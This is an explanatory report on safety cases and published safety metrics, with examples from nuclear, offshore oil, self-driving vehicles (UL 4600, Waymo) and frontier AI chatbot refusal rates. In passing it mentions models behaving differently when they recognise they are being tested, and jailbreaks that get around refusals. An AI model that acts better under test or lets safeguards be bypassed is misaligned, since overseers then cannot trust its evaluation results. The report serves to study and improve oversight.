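# Public safety metrics and the safety case behind them

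## What is a safety case, and what is a public safety metric?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually for a regulator. Developers of self-driving vehicles adopted the method later, and since 2024 researchers and some companies have tried to adapt it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A public safety metric is any measured quantity bearing on safety that a company publishes, such as crashes per million miles or the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses. Outsiders usually see the metrics but not the safety case needed to interpret them, which tends to stay inside the company or go to a regulator in confidence.

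*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence, which wanted the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A safety case needs several distinct parts to meet that standard.

A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the argument depends on. The top claim is that the system is safe enough, and the writer splits it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. Evidence means test results, incident records, design analyses, and reports from outside experts. The argument explains why this evidence, if sound, shows that the claim is true. Writers leave out the argument more easily than any other part. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting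 the two. A safety case also includes assumptions, which the writer takes as true without proving them, and the operating context, which covers who uses the system, where, and with what safeguards switched on.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The top claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to do such harm even if it tries, and this is broken down into a list of capabilities the model must not have. The evidence comes from capability tests and a report from outside testers. One assumption is that better prompting and tooling will add no more than about a year's worth of expected progress. Once progress uses up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.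 The paper presents the case as an illustration and does not claim that the argument is sound, but readers can see what would invalidate it, which they often can't do with real published numbers. The developer also has the burden of proof, since the system is presumed unsafe at the start.

The operating context can change which claims belong in a safety case. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) gives the example of Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company. When a human operator rides along, Aurora's case includes claims about hiring, training and monitoring that person. When nobody is aboard, Aurora drops those claims and adds others, for instance that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe state after a fault.

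### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry was the first to have to produce safety cases. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licensing and the duty to produce a safety case, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators submit a safety case for each installation, as Thompson and Taylor (2018) note in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* Regulations of 1992 put some of the inquiry's principal recommendations into law, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995),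 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

These laws reflected a change in what regulators asked for. Older rules often prescribed specific precautions, such as inspecting every safety device on a power press after setting the tools. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how the installation meets it. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, gives the usual goal as reducing risk to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable". In British law, that means an operator must keep adding precautions until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. So "safe enough" has a legal meaning on an oil platform, even if people argue about how to apply it. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton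 and colleagues listed how to specify a safety case's top claim as an open problem, and conceded that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

Wilkinson thought that most of the benefit of a safety case came from writing it. One platform operator, while preparing its case, noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the ministry outsourced the case in 2004–5 and got a large amount of paper, while a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s had raised no concern. Safety engineers call this kind of failure "paper safety".

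In aviation, air traffic services use safety cases, and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, distinguishes a case for an ongoing service from a case for a change to the system. Aircraft certification does not require a safety case, yet airliners have extremely low accident rates. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because it seemed obvious that written reasoning is better than unwritten reasoning. That is weak support for the claim that safety cases prevent accidents, but better support for the more modest claim that outsiders cannot check reasoning unless it is written down.

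### Metrics and indicators

Few measurements of a system can show that a claim about its safety may be wrong. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines the ones that can for UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. A safety performance indicator, or SPI, is a safety metric tied to one claim by a threshold, so that crossing the threshold casts doubt on the claim. Suppose one camera on a self-driving car misses 1% of the objects it should detect. Whether that is good enough depends on what the other sensors catch and where the car drives, so the 1% alone is a metric but not an SPI.

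A car owner who measures 3 mm of tread on her tyres has a safety metric. It becomes an SPI once she ties it to a claim ("these tyres grip a wet road") and a threshold, such as the British legal minimum of 1.6 mm. Below 1.6 mm, she should stop believing the claim. Above it, she still can't be sure, because old, hardened rubber can slide with plenty of tread left. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) stresses that, for SPIs in general, a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine.

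Tread depth is also a leading indicator, a sign of danger that appears before harm occurs. The number of times the car has slid into something is a lagging indicator, a measure of harm that has already occurred. For self-driving cars, Koopman and Kane give pedestrians missed by a single sensor as an example of a leading indicator and collisions on real roads as an example of a lagging one.

Lagging indicators are easier to believe because they record events that have happened, such as crashes. But HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants, warns that companies which watch only their failures find weaknesses after something has gone wrong, and that chance often decides whether a failure is minor or catastrophic. A clean record can also be due to luck, as the Health Foundation, a British charity, said of hospitals in *A proactive approach to safety management*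 (2013). UL 4600 therefore does not let a developer rely on lagging indicators alone.

The boundary between the two kinds is less clear than the tyre example suggests. HSE counts a near miss as lagging because a safeguard has already failed, even though nobody was hurt and the event may well be a sign of worse to come. Hopkins (2009) examined the HSE guide and found the distinction popular but problematic.

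UL 4600 recommends that developers compare what their leading indicators predicted with what the lagging ones later showed, and recalibrate. A company with a fleet on the road can do this, but a frontier AI developer can't do it for a catastrophe that has never happened. Its tests for catastrophic risk are therefore leading indicators with no record of outcomes to calibrate them against.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

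AI developers publish several kinds of document that readers could mistake for a safety case. One is the safety framework, a developer's policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Twelve leading companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues (2024) add that a safety case requires more than showing that a model complies with the framework. The developer must also argue that complying keeps the risk acceptable, which means defending the thresholds it chose for itself.

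A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a report of test results and safety findings that a developer publishes with a model. The developer need not connect this evidence to a claim that the model is safe enough. A risk report gathers the evidence for and against risk at a company, including incidents and gaps. It differs from a safety case mainly in that its writers need not conclude that the risk is low. Researchers disagree about whether a company should publish a risk report or a safety case.

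A refusal rate is a finding in a system card, while a framework might set a minimum for it. In a risk report, it would appear alongside the attacks that succeeded. In a safety case, it would have to support a stated claim.

### Who receives the information

Regulators have the most power to act on what they receive, at least in the older industries. Wilkinson describes offshore specialists who assess the safety case, check it against what happens on the installation, and can prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings. Once the regulator accepts a case, it is an offence to run the installation any other way. Site visits matter as much as reading the case, because inspectors found well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases made conditions look better than they were. This work requires expert staff, and Sujan and colleagues report that regulators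 often have too few.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. It can rerun tests, look for failures the developer missed, and challenge the argument in the safety case. In the process Buhl and colleagues drew up at the AI Security Institute, a red team (people whose job is to attack the case) either returns the case to its writer with objections or passes it to the decision-maker. The evaluator can do no more than this unless a law or contract gives it further power. How much it can find out depends on the access it is given, usually by the developer. Anthropic, for example, has committed to publishing its risk reports with minimal information removed and to giving external reviewers a private version.

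The public includes customers, journalists, academics without special access, and people who share the road with a driverless car. They can compare companies, notice when an incident contradicts a published figure, refuse to use the product, or press for new laws, but they can't inspect the system or make the company answer their questions. Safety cases are usually confidential, and publishing one in full might not help much. A single case can involve hundreds or thousands of pieces of evidence, according to Beuse and Lieu, who recommend a report that sets out the claims and puts the evidence in context. Whether such a report informs readers or merely reassures them depends on its evidence transparency, meaning whether the company publishes enough of the evidence for readers to reach their own conclusion.

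### One number, several claims

Beuse and Lieu write that "evidence without a claim is simply trivia", and a claim without evidence is baseless. Published safety numbers can have either problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a typical example: "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench". HarmBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of harmful requests for testing models. A reader could take the figure to support at least four different claims.

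| Claim | What else the reader would need | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| This version refused 94% of these prompts | The prompts, the scoring rules, the exact model version | A rerun with a clearly different result |
| It is harder to misuse than its predecessor | The older model's result on the same prompts with the same scoring | An older model that did as well or better |
| A determined person cannot get dangerous help from it | Results from skilled attackers with many attempts | One attack that works reliably |
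| It is safe enough to release | A reason why 94% suffices, and evidence about behaviour outside the test | Evidence of unacceptable risk in real use |

The 94% figure nearly establishes the first claim but gives little support to the third. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 46% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the failures may cluster. The average would be 94% whether the failures were all requests for rude jokes or all requests about weapons.

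Vishwarupe and colleagues call the claim about release normative because it asserts that the model is safe *enough*, whereas a benchmark score is descriptive. To get from the score to the claim, a developer has to defend a threshold and assume that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. That assumption has become harder to make because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

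If a company publishes only the sentence "our safeguards are adequate", without the number, readers know what it wants them to believe but can't check it. Adding the number helps less than one might expect. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that claims like the HarmBench one typically lack the prompts, the instructions to raters, and the rationale for the threshold. Without these, readers have no traceability, the ability to follow a number to the claim it supports and a claim to the evidence for it. If the model scored 91% next year, nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards were still adequate.

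## How does a reported number trace back to a claim?

Self-driving vehicle engineers have worked on tying safety numbers to claims for longer than AI developers have. Much of their method comes from the UL 4600 standard and a few papers that build on it.

### UL 4600 and its chapter on metrics

Underwriters Laboratories (2020), a non-profit standards body, published UL 4600 in April 2020. The standard covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, and requires the developer to write a safety case. A third edition in March 2023 added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Companies still measure themselves against the standard. For example, Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* lists UL 4600 among the benchmarks that an engineering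 firm used to review Aurora's case.

As Ratiu and colleagues summarise it, Chapter 16, on metrics, requires the developer to build SPIs into the safety case, record every time one crosses its threshold, and use the results to improve the vehicle. The developer must also use other field data to check whether the indicators predict anything. Other chapters require SPI data to stay linked to the configuration it came from, and require a developer assessing a software update to consider whether the SPIs need to change too.

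Fratrik and Nneji (2020), presenting for the safety firm Edge Case Research, said SPIs should answer three questions: is the system behaving safely, are the assumptions in the safety case true, and do the field data match what the developer expected? A crash count mostly helps answer the first question. The other two require measurements that developers rarely include in press releases, such as how often a backup computer has to take over.

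When UL 4600 was published, Underwriters Laboratories said the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore both conform to it while disagreeing about how many crashes are too many. According to the scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for a good safety case.

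UL 4600 also does not require companies to make anything public. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that an independent assessor must audit the safety case for completeness and traceability. But the assessor can come from inside the company, and the company need not show the technical content to anyone outside. The assessor's report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the safety case. UL 4600 is a good guide to what traceability requires, but by default only insiders benefit from that traceability.

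### What turns a metric into an indicator

Chapter 16 defines SPIs broadly, as performance metrics that relate specifically to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane worried that developers would stretch this definition to include figures with little bearing on safety, such as how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers like a smooth ride, but a jerky one may or may not come with the kind of sloppy control that causes crashes. Smoothness is a key performance indicator (KPI), the usual business term for a measure of how good a product is.

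Under their narrower definition, an SPI is a metric, supported by evidence, that uses a threshold "to condition a claim in a safety case". Each part of this excludes something:

- **The metric** can describe the product, the way people built it, or the way they operate it. Incidents per million kilometres qualify, and so do maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs.
- **The evidence** has to be a measurement. A failure rate that someone calculated from theory does not count.
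- **The threshold** can be as complicated as the developer likes, but comparing the metric with it has to give an answer of true or false.
- **Conditioning a claim** means more than casting doubt on it. If the comparison comes out false, the developer has to treat the claim as false and repair the argument.

By this definition, a 94% refusal rate published on its own is a KPI, however much it sounds like a safety finding.

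Comparing reported incidents with the rate a safety case allows often makes sense only across a whole fleet. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. As Koopman and Kane point out, a single car having such an incident doesn't invalidate the case, because that incident may be the one allowed. If the true rate were exactly the allowed rate, a fleet would have a 39% chance of at least one incident in its first 50 million km. Two incidents in the first 10 million km would suggest that the true rate is higher, since the chance of that at the allowed rate is only about 1 in 200.

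Koopman's earlier post, *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), explains more clearly what SPIs are for. Some measure the behavior of the whole vehicle by counting crashes, near misses and broken traffic rules. Others track whether faults are more common than the designers assumed. For example, a car might have two redundant computers, each expected to fail once a year. If one crashes every ten minutes, the passengers notice nothing because the other keeps driving, but the risk that both will fail together is far higher than the safety case allows. Someone has to count the failures to discover this.

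SPIs can also count surprises, such as an object that the car's software keeps reclassifying, and track how well the car recovers from faults. If the safety case assumes that a fallback mode works 99% of the time and it works only 90% of the time, it fails ten times as often as assumed.

### The safety measurement basis

Developers can use Koopman and Kane's definition to detect when a claim is in doubt, but not to measure how much more dangerous the system has become. To measure that, Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use a "safety measurement basis", the full set of a system's measurements and their links to the safety case. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position relative to the runway's centreline, and must avoid running off the side of the runway. The numbers are illustrative, but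 they show how each layer depends on the one below.

Measures are what people or instruments can observe directly, such as whether the network handed over control when it should have. Metrics are calculations on measures, such as the number of failed handovers. An indicator adds a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which to count. In the example, the indicator allows no more than 2 failed handovers in 10 taxi operations at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway. Links connect each indicator to the parts of the safety case it bears on, which can be claims (the handover mechanism is effective), assumptions (the centreline markings are obscured 5% of the time), or the barriers between a fault and an accident.

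The threshold of 2 in 10 comes from testing. The mechanism failed 8 of 32 flight tests, which gives an estimated reliability of 75%. Denney and Pai require a reliability one standard deviation above that estimate, which is about 83%, or at least 8 successes in 10.

Ten operations is a small sample, though. A mechanism exactly 75% reliable would fail this threshold 47% of the time, and one only 60% reliable would pass 17% of the time. An indicator like this can prompt an investigation, but it shouldn't settle on its own whether the claim is true.

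Now suppose the airport wants to move aircraft off the runway faster, so operators let the network keep control for longer before it hands over. Four handovers fail in the next 10 operations. Denney and Pai combine these with the test results, and the estimated reliability falls from 75% to 71%. They also raise the estimate of how often the markings are obscured from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes in the risk model, the chance of running off the runway rises by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations, but the official risk category is still "low".

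Then the operators relax the emergency braking as well. The estimated chance reaches 24 per 100,000, 15 times the approved baseline and above the acceptable limit. It can reach that level without any aircraft leaving the runway. Safety researchers call this practical drift. People loosen one precaution after another for sensible operational reasons, and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk.

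A coarse rating would have hidden the first increase in the example, since a company that published only "low risk" would have published the same words before and after. Denney and Pai also insist that operators keep counting failures by the original definition even after changing how the mechanism works. If the operators had redefined a failed handover to suit the new practice, some or all of the four failures could have disappeared from the count, and the figure would have looked stable while the system got worse. A reader comparing this year's number with last year's therefore needs to know that the definition stayed the same.

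### When is a set of indicators sufficient?

A well-made indicator covers one claim, and a safety case may contain hundreds. Ratiu and colleagues treat it as a separate claim that the indicators together keep the safety case valid, and they break that claim into subclaims. The developer has to show that it chose and maintains the indicators properly, that it collects and analyses every threshold crossing in time, and that it responds effectively.

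Coverage is the hardest part of choosing indicators. A developer needs enough lagging indicators to capture every loss, incident and near miss at the level of the whole system, and enough leading indicators to warn of losses early enough for the safety team to act. Every important part of the argument also needs an indicator. A developer could have excellent crash statistics and good sensor metrics but no indicator for its claims about maintenance.

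Indicators need upkeep because their thresholds can become obsolete when the vehicle, its surroundings or the safety case changes. Suppose a camera's miss rate was acceptable because a second sensor could detect what the camera missed. If the company removes the second sensor, the camera's miss rate stays the same and still meets the threshold, but the claim it supports may now be false.

The company can respond by changing the vehicle, how people operate it, or the safety case itself. Ratiu and colleagues mention lowering the vehicle's speed, keeping it out of certain areas, and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. How quickly the company must act depends on the size of both the problem and the fleet, because a thousand cars run into a rare hazard much sooner than ten do.

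The paper is an early version of the argument, and its authors have yet to validate it in practice. Readers of a company's safety page can still use it as a checklist to ask which claims the published figures leave out, and whether anyone has updated the thresholds since the last major product change.

### Dynamic safety cases for AI models

A dynamic safety case is one that a developer revises in response to such measurements. Denney, Habli and Pai introduced the term in 2015 for systems in general. The idea suits AI models well because a developer can change a model's behaviour quickly.

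An indicator needs to be tied to a specific claim. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) start with the broad claim that a model lacks capabilities that would pose unacceptable cyber risks, and divide it into narrower and narrower sub-claims, each with its own evidence. They note that existing practices such as capability tests already rest on this kind of argument, though it usually stays implicit.

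*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) extends SPIs to AI. In its pattern for updates, the top claim is that an AI system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim with evidence that the update went through formal change control, that safety benchmarks show no statistically significant decline compared with the previous version or another system, and that the SPIs are still "within pre-declared acceptance bounds". An audit trail records that someone revalidated the safety case and approved the new version.

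Declaring the bounds in advance is the most valuable part of this pattern, because a developer that sees the result first can always find a reason why it is good enough. The benchmark comparison is weaker than it sounds, because "no significant decline" may only mean that the benchmark was too small to detect one. If the old version of a model complied with 2 of 3,000 harmful requests and the new version with 6, the rate has tripled, but the difference would not be significant on a standard statistical test.

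A safety case can become outdated even when the model stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes the work as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", since attackers may discover new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), or the non-AI steps towards causing harm may become easier. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a developer state in advance which events force a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capabilities or new intelligence about threats. The developer should also state in advance the limits on model version, deployment context and capability beyond which the safety case no longer holds. The reviewers write that without some such mechanism, even a good safety case "degrades silently". They also found that the DeepMind paper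 did not define the system its safety case was supposed to cover. Without that definition, it is hard to notice that the system has changed.

Developers' policies can be vague about when new results require a change to the safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises one company for saying it may update its safety cases after monitoring a released model, but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Without a definition of "necessary", no published number would require the company to make an update.

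### A worked example: 99.93% blocked

In an invented example, a developer claims in its safety case that its chatbot gives a useful answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests of one kind. Testers make 3,000 attempts and 2 succeed, so the developer announces "99.93% blocked".

The observed failure rate is 2 in 3,000, or about 0.07%, which is below the claimed limit of 0.1%, but a model that doesn't meet the claim could easily get a result this low. A model whose true failure rate was exactly 0.1% would let through 3 attempts in 3,000 on average, and would let through 2 or fewer by chance in 42% of such tests.

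The usual way to allow for luck is to calculate an upper bound. Take a possible true failure rate *p* and ask how likely it is that a test would find 2 or fewer successes. As *p* goes up, this gets less likely. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ + 3000*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹⁹ + (3000 × 2999 / 2) *p*²(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹⁸ = 0.05

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly 0, 1 and 2 successes. When *p* is small, it is simpler to work with the expected number of successes, λ = 3000*p*, and the equation becomes approximately

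e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05

which gives λ ≈ 6.3. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 6.3/3,000, or 0.21%. That is more than twice the limit in the claim, so the test does not support the claim.

With no successes, only the first term remains, so (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. This gives λ = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 and an upper bound of about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* independent trials with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*. Zero successes in 3,000 attempts would only just have supported the claim.

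The 95% means that, if the assumptions hold, a developer who calculates bounds this way over many tests will get one at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's true rate is below 0.21%.

The test doesn't show that the claim is false, either. That would take 7 or more successes in 3,000 attempts, a count that a model at the 0.1% limit would rarely produce.

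| Successes in 3,000 | Headline | 95% upper bound | The claim of under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% blocked | 0.10% | Just supported |
| 1 | 99.97% blocked | 0.16% | Unsettled |
| 2 | 99.93% blocked | 0.21% | Unsettled |
| 7 | 99.77% blocked | 0.44% | Contradicted |

All four headlines sound favorable. The table also shows that the true-or-false rule in Koopman and Kane's definition needs care when the metric comes from a sample. If the developer sets the threshold on the upper bound ("the bound must stay below 0.1%"), crossing it means the claim has lost its support, and more testing might restore that support. If successes continued at a rate of 2 per 3,000, the developer would need about 27,000 attempts to bring the bound below 0.1%.

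### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Attempts on chatbots seldom fit those assumptions. Suppose the 3,000 requests are really 30 basic requests, each reworded 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the test contains only 30 independent attempts, and a perfect score gives a bound of about 10%. The effective number of attempts will usually be between 30 and 3,000. To estimate it, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound after a perfect score is 1.1%, eleven times the limit in the claim.

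Denney and Pai use the same kind of model for their taxiing aircraft, but warn that it may be appropriate only at first. As data accumulate, someone has to recheck that its preconditions hold.

Adaptive attackers are a more serious problem. The formula estimates how often attempts like those in the test succeed, but a real attacker learns from each refusal, changes approach, and repeats or shares whatever works. Once someone finds a reliable jailbreak, the failure rate for people who use it might be close to 100%, and the original 3,000 attempts provide no information about this. A larger test of the same kind would not help, so the developer would need one in which skilled people try to break the safeguards over days or weeks. It would also need to report a different measure, such as the hours of effort before the first success.

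The system also has to stay the same. Strigini writes in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that inferring safety from accident-free driving assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. Suppose a chatbot's developer reacts to a bad result in a common way, by patching the two holes that the testers found and rerunning the same 3,000 requests. Even if none succeeds, the developer can't claim the 0.1% bound without testing on new requests, because it has adjusted the model to fit the old ones. The formula also doesn't account for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

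### What has to accompany a published number

Eight pieces of information would let an outsider follow the number in the example. The details below are invented too.

| Published with the number | In the example | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests of this kind get a useful answer | What the number is supposed to show |
| Threshold | The upper bound must be below 0.1% | What result would count as bad |
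| Denominator | 3,000 attempts, based on 600 different requests | Whether 2 successes is a lot |
| System version | The March release, with its input filter on | Whether the result applies to the product they use |
| Test conditions | Ten paid testers, one message per attempt, written rules for what counts as "useful" | How hard anyone tried |
| Time window | Tested 1–14 March, valid until the model or filter changes | Whether the result is out of date |
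| Uncertainty | Upper bound of 0.21%, or higher if attempts are related | How much could be luck |
| Action | Limit the feature to vetted customers and retest with new requests | Whether a bad result has any consequences |

Companies could publish most of this in a paragraph. The test conditions are the most sensitive item, because a full list of the requests might help attackers, but the number of testers and the scoring rules reveal little.

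A claim and an action turn a measurement into a commitment. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, quotes such a commitment from an earlier version of one framework, which required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark for whether models lie, for deployment. Unlike a bare score, this requirement ties the metric to a threshold and a decision. But readers would still want to know which safety claim is true of a model that is dishonest 45% of the time and false of one that is dishonest 55% of the time.

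Who sets the threshold also matters. In the scheme for monitoring automated vehicles in TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, manufacturers and operators collect the data, along with information on context and exposure to risk. The regulator develops the safety targets and thresholds, the approval authority is accountable for them, and the manufacturer is only consulted. When a company sets its own threshold, even a good one, the public has to trust its judgement about what is acceptable as well as its measurements.

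### Following the example in both directions

With these eight entries, a reader can trace "99.93% blocked" to the claims it is meant to support. The figure comes from 2 successes in 3,000 attempts, which give an upper bound of 0.21% on the success rate. That is above the threshold of 0.1%, so the claim about harmful requests lacks support. In the developer's safety case, that claim supports a broader one, that safeguards keep this kind of misuse acceptably rare, and the broader claim supports the top claim that the chatbot is safe enough to release. The reader now knows that the top claim is missing one of its supports, and can check whether the developer has limited the feature as it said it would.

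A reader who works down from the top claim can find gaps that a reader working only up from the headline number would miss. Suppose the developer argues that misuse will be acceptably rare because the model refuses harmful requests, staff detect and ban people who keep trying, and the few answers that get through do limited damage. The 99.93% figure is evidence only about the refusals. No published figure shows how quickly staff ban people. The claim about refusals also assumes that the testers' requests resemble those of real users, which nothing measures.

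Denney and Pai give a more formal version of this check. They define one operation that extracts all the indicators from an argument and another that builds a skeleton argument around a set of indicators. If an engineer builds a skeleton from a set of indicators and then extracts the indicators from it, the result should be the same set. If the engineer instead extracts the indicators from a full argument and builds a skeleton around them, the full argument should include all the reasoning in that skeleton. It can contain extra reasoning, but it must include everything the indicators depend on.

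Engineers with access to the whole safety case can trace a reported number to the claim it supports, and can also start from a claim and look for the numbers that support it. The public can do the first if the number is well documented, but can do the second only if the company publishes its claims, including those it has no numbers for.

### What indicators cannot do

An indicator can undermine a claim but cannot prove it, because the claim may fail in a way the indicator doesn't measure. In the invented example, a perfect score would not have shown whether the chatbot resists requests in other languages or requests spread over a long conversation. The developer can add an indicator for each of these, but the list of indicators would still be incomplete.

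A safety case contains too many claims for each to have its own indicator, so some claims always go unmonitored. Companies tend to measure what is easy to count. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that blocking a fire engine or driving past a stopped school bus is a safety incident even when nobody gets hurt. A company that tracked only injuries per mile would not count such incidents.

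Ratiu and colleagues also raise objections to their own argument. The real world may be too varied for any set of indicators to be sufficient, the warnings may come too late, or the response may not work. Because they can't rule these out in advance, they propose "meta-SPIs", indicators that monitor the other indicators. One would trigger if an SPI crossed its threshold again before the safety team had finished analysing the previous crossing, which would suggest that the team was falling behind. Another would trigger if a loss occurred without any warning from the lower-level indicators.

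That last SPI only works after a loss, so it is little use to a developer whose safety case is about preventing a catastrophe. A related meta-SPI looks more useful because a near miss can be enough to trigger it. It goes off whenever a higher-level claim turns out to be false and nothing below it gave a warning.

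## What do self-driving companies publish about safety, and how far can it be traced?

Developers of self-driving cars and trucks have published safety numbers for longer than any other AI companies. Many of them also write safety cases, which mostly stay private. Waymo reports crash rates, Aurora publishes the claims in its safety case but not most of the evidence, and Tesla reports the average distance its cars travel between crashes.

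### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities. On its Safety Impact Hub, it compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 with nobody in the driver's seat, and includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

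| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

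Waymo publishes the reductions and shows its intervals as bars on a chart. The first three pairs of counts are calculated from its percentages. The intervals in the table account for random variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact. This leaves out little random variation, because people drive billions of miles in these cities, but it also ignores the possibility that the human rate is the wrong one to use.

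The evidence for single cities can be much weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

The reduction also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, the figures are 88 and 169.

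### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Crash statistics are collected differently for human drivers and driverless cars. Under a 2021 order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo has had to report even light scrapes, whereas people often don't report their crashes at all. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 Waymo crashes in federal records over six months. That number is uninformative without the mileage and severity, much as a refusal rate is without the prompts.

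To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human fleet, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver involves only one Waymo. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a driverless fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look worse than it is.

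Waymo then adjusts for where its taxis drive:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area *i*) × (human crash rate in area *i*)

Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times elsewhere. A taxi fleet that does 75% of its driving downtown gets a benchmark of 5, even if the citywide average is 3. Weighting the benchmark this way is reasonable, but it makes the benchmark depend on a model as well as on crash records.

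Waymo also raises its human benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about a third lower, and the reduction would still be roughly 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

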